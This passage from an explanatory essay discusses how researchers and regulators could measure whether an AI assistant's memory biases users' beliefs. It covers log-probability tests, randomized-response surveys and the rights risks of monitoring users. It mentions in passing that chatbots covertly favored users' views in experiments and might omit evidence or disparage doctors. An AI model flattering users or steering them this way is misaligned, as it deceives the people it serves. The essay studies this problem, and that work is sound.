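A downloaded model is in one way easier to test than ChatGPT, because a tester can read the probability it gives to each word. She can then calculate how likely the sentence "Health agencies recommend a yearly flu shot" is with Marta's notes and without them. This removes the chance variation that makes single comparisons unreliable. However, it measures only one wording, and the model could make the same point in many others, so she would still need to sample whole answers. She would also have to test the version people use, which may differ from hers because anyone can modify a downloaded model or give it new instructions.

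Users can still donate their logs, since they hold the only copies, but they could also share much less. For example, 10,000 volunteers could install a program that runs paired tests on their own devices to check whether memory made the assistant omit an important fact. Each device would then toss a virtual coin and report the true result on heads or a random yes or no on tails, so nobody who sees a "yes" could tell whether it is true.

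The researcher can still estimate the true rate from the total. If memory had this effect for 12 percent of the volunteers, about 600 of the 5,000 devices that tossed heads would report yes, along with about 2,500 of the others. The researcher would subtract the expected 2,500 from the 3,100 yeses, leaving 600 of 5,000, or 12 percent, with a margin of error of about 2 points.

The method can measure a common bias in answers, but it fails for a rare effect such as a collapse of trust. If the effect occurred in 1 user in 1,300, the truthful devices would add about four yeses to the total, while chance alone typically moves the total by more than forty. Detecting an effect that rare with privacy this strong would require far more devices.

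### Oversight and the policing of belief

The argument for outside access starts with the access companies already have. OpenAI holds its users' ordinary conversations, decides what the model does with them, and earns money when people return. If nobody else can examine the conversations, the public has to rely on OpenAI's own account of the effects. Users can't give informed consent to an influence they can't notice, and people in the experiments mostly failed to notice when a chatbot favored their views. Freedom of opinion arguably includes some protection from covert influence.

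On the other hand, people tell assistants things they have told nobody else. If Marta thought that an official or a professor might read her chats, even with her name removed, she might stop asking about her tiredness and miss an answer that might have sent her to a doctor. Removing a name also doesn't always hide who someone is. Anyone who knows the family would recognize a woman on an all-meat diet who is quarreling with her sister over their mother's house.

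The greater danger is a body that searches for people with closed minds. A monitor reading transcripts can't easily observe how someone responds to evidence, so it would probably rely on signs such as distrust of official sources. Those signs also fit a patient whose doctors really have missed something, or Nguyen's example of an opponent of the Nazis in 1930s Germany. Monitoring for them would also produce a list of citizens who no longer believe the authorities, which would be most useful to an untrustworthy government.

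Even a well-meaning monitor would probably accuse far more people wrongly than rightly. A letter warning Marta that her opinions seemed to be closing to outside views would also give her more reason for suspicion than her assistant ever had.

The European Parliament and Council list private life, data protection and freedom of expression among the rights that companies must not endanger. A company that began scoring its users' beliefs to reduce one systemic risk might therefore have to report the scoring as another. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights is stricter about opinions. It lets governments restrict expression in some circumstances, but it allows no exceptions to the right to hold an opinion without interference.

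Regulators could avoid much of the conflict by examining assistants rather than users. Paired tests with invented people, the companies' own experiments and aggregate data from many conversations could show whether memory makes an assistant omit evidence or disparage doctors. A regulator could then order a company to fix either problem without learning anyone's name. Studies that people agree to join could examine whether they have stopped listening, but would miss those who would never agree, probably including Marta in October.
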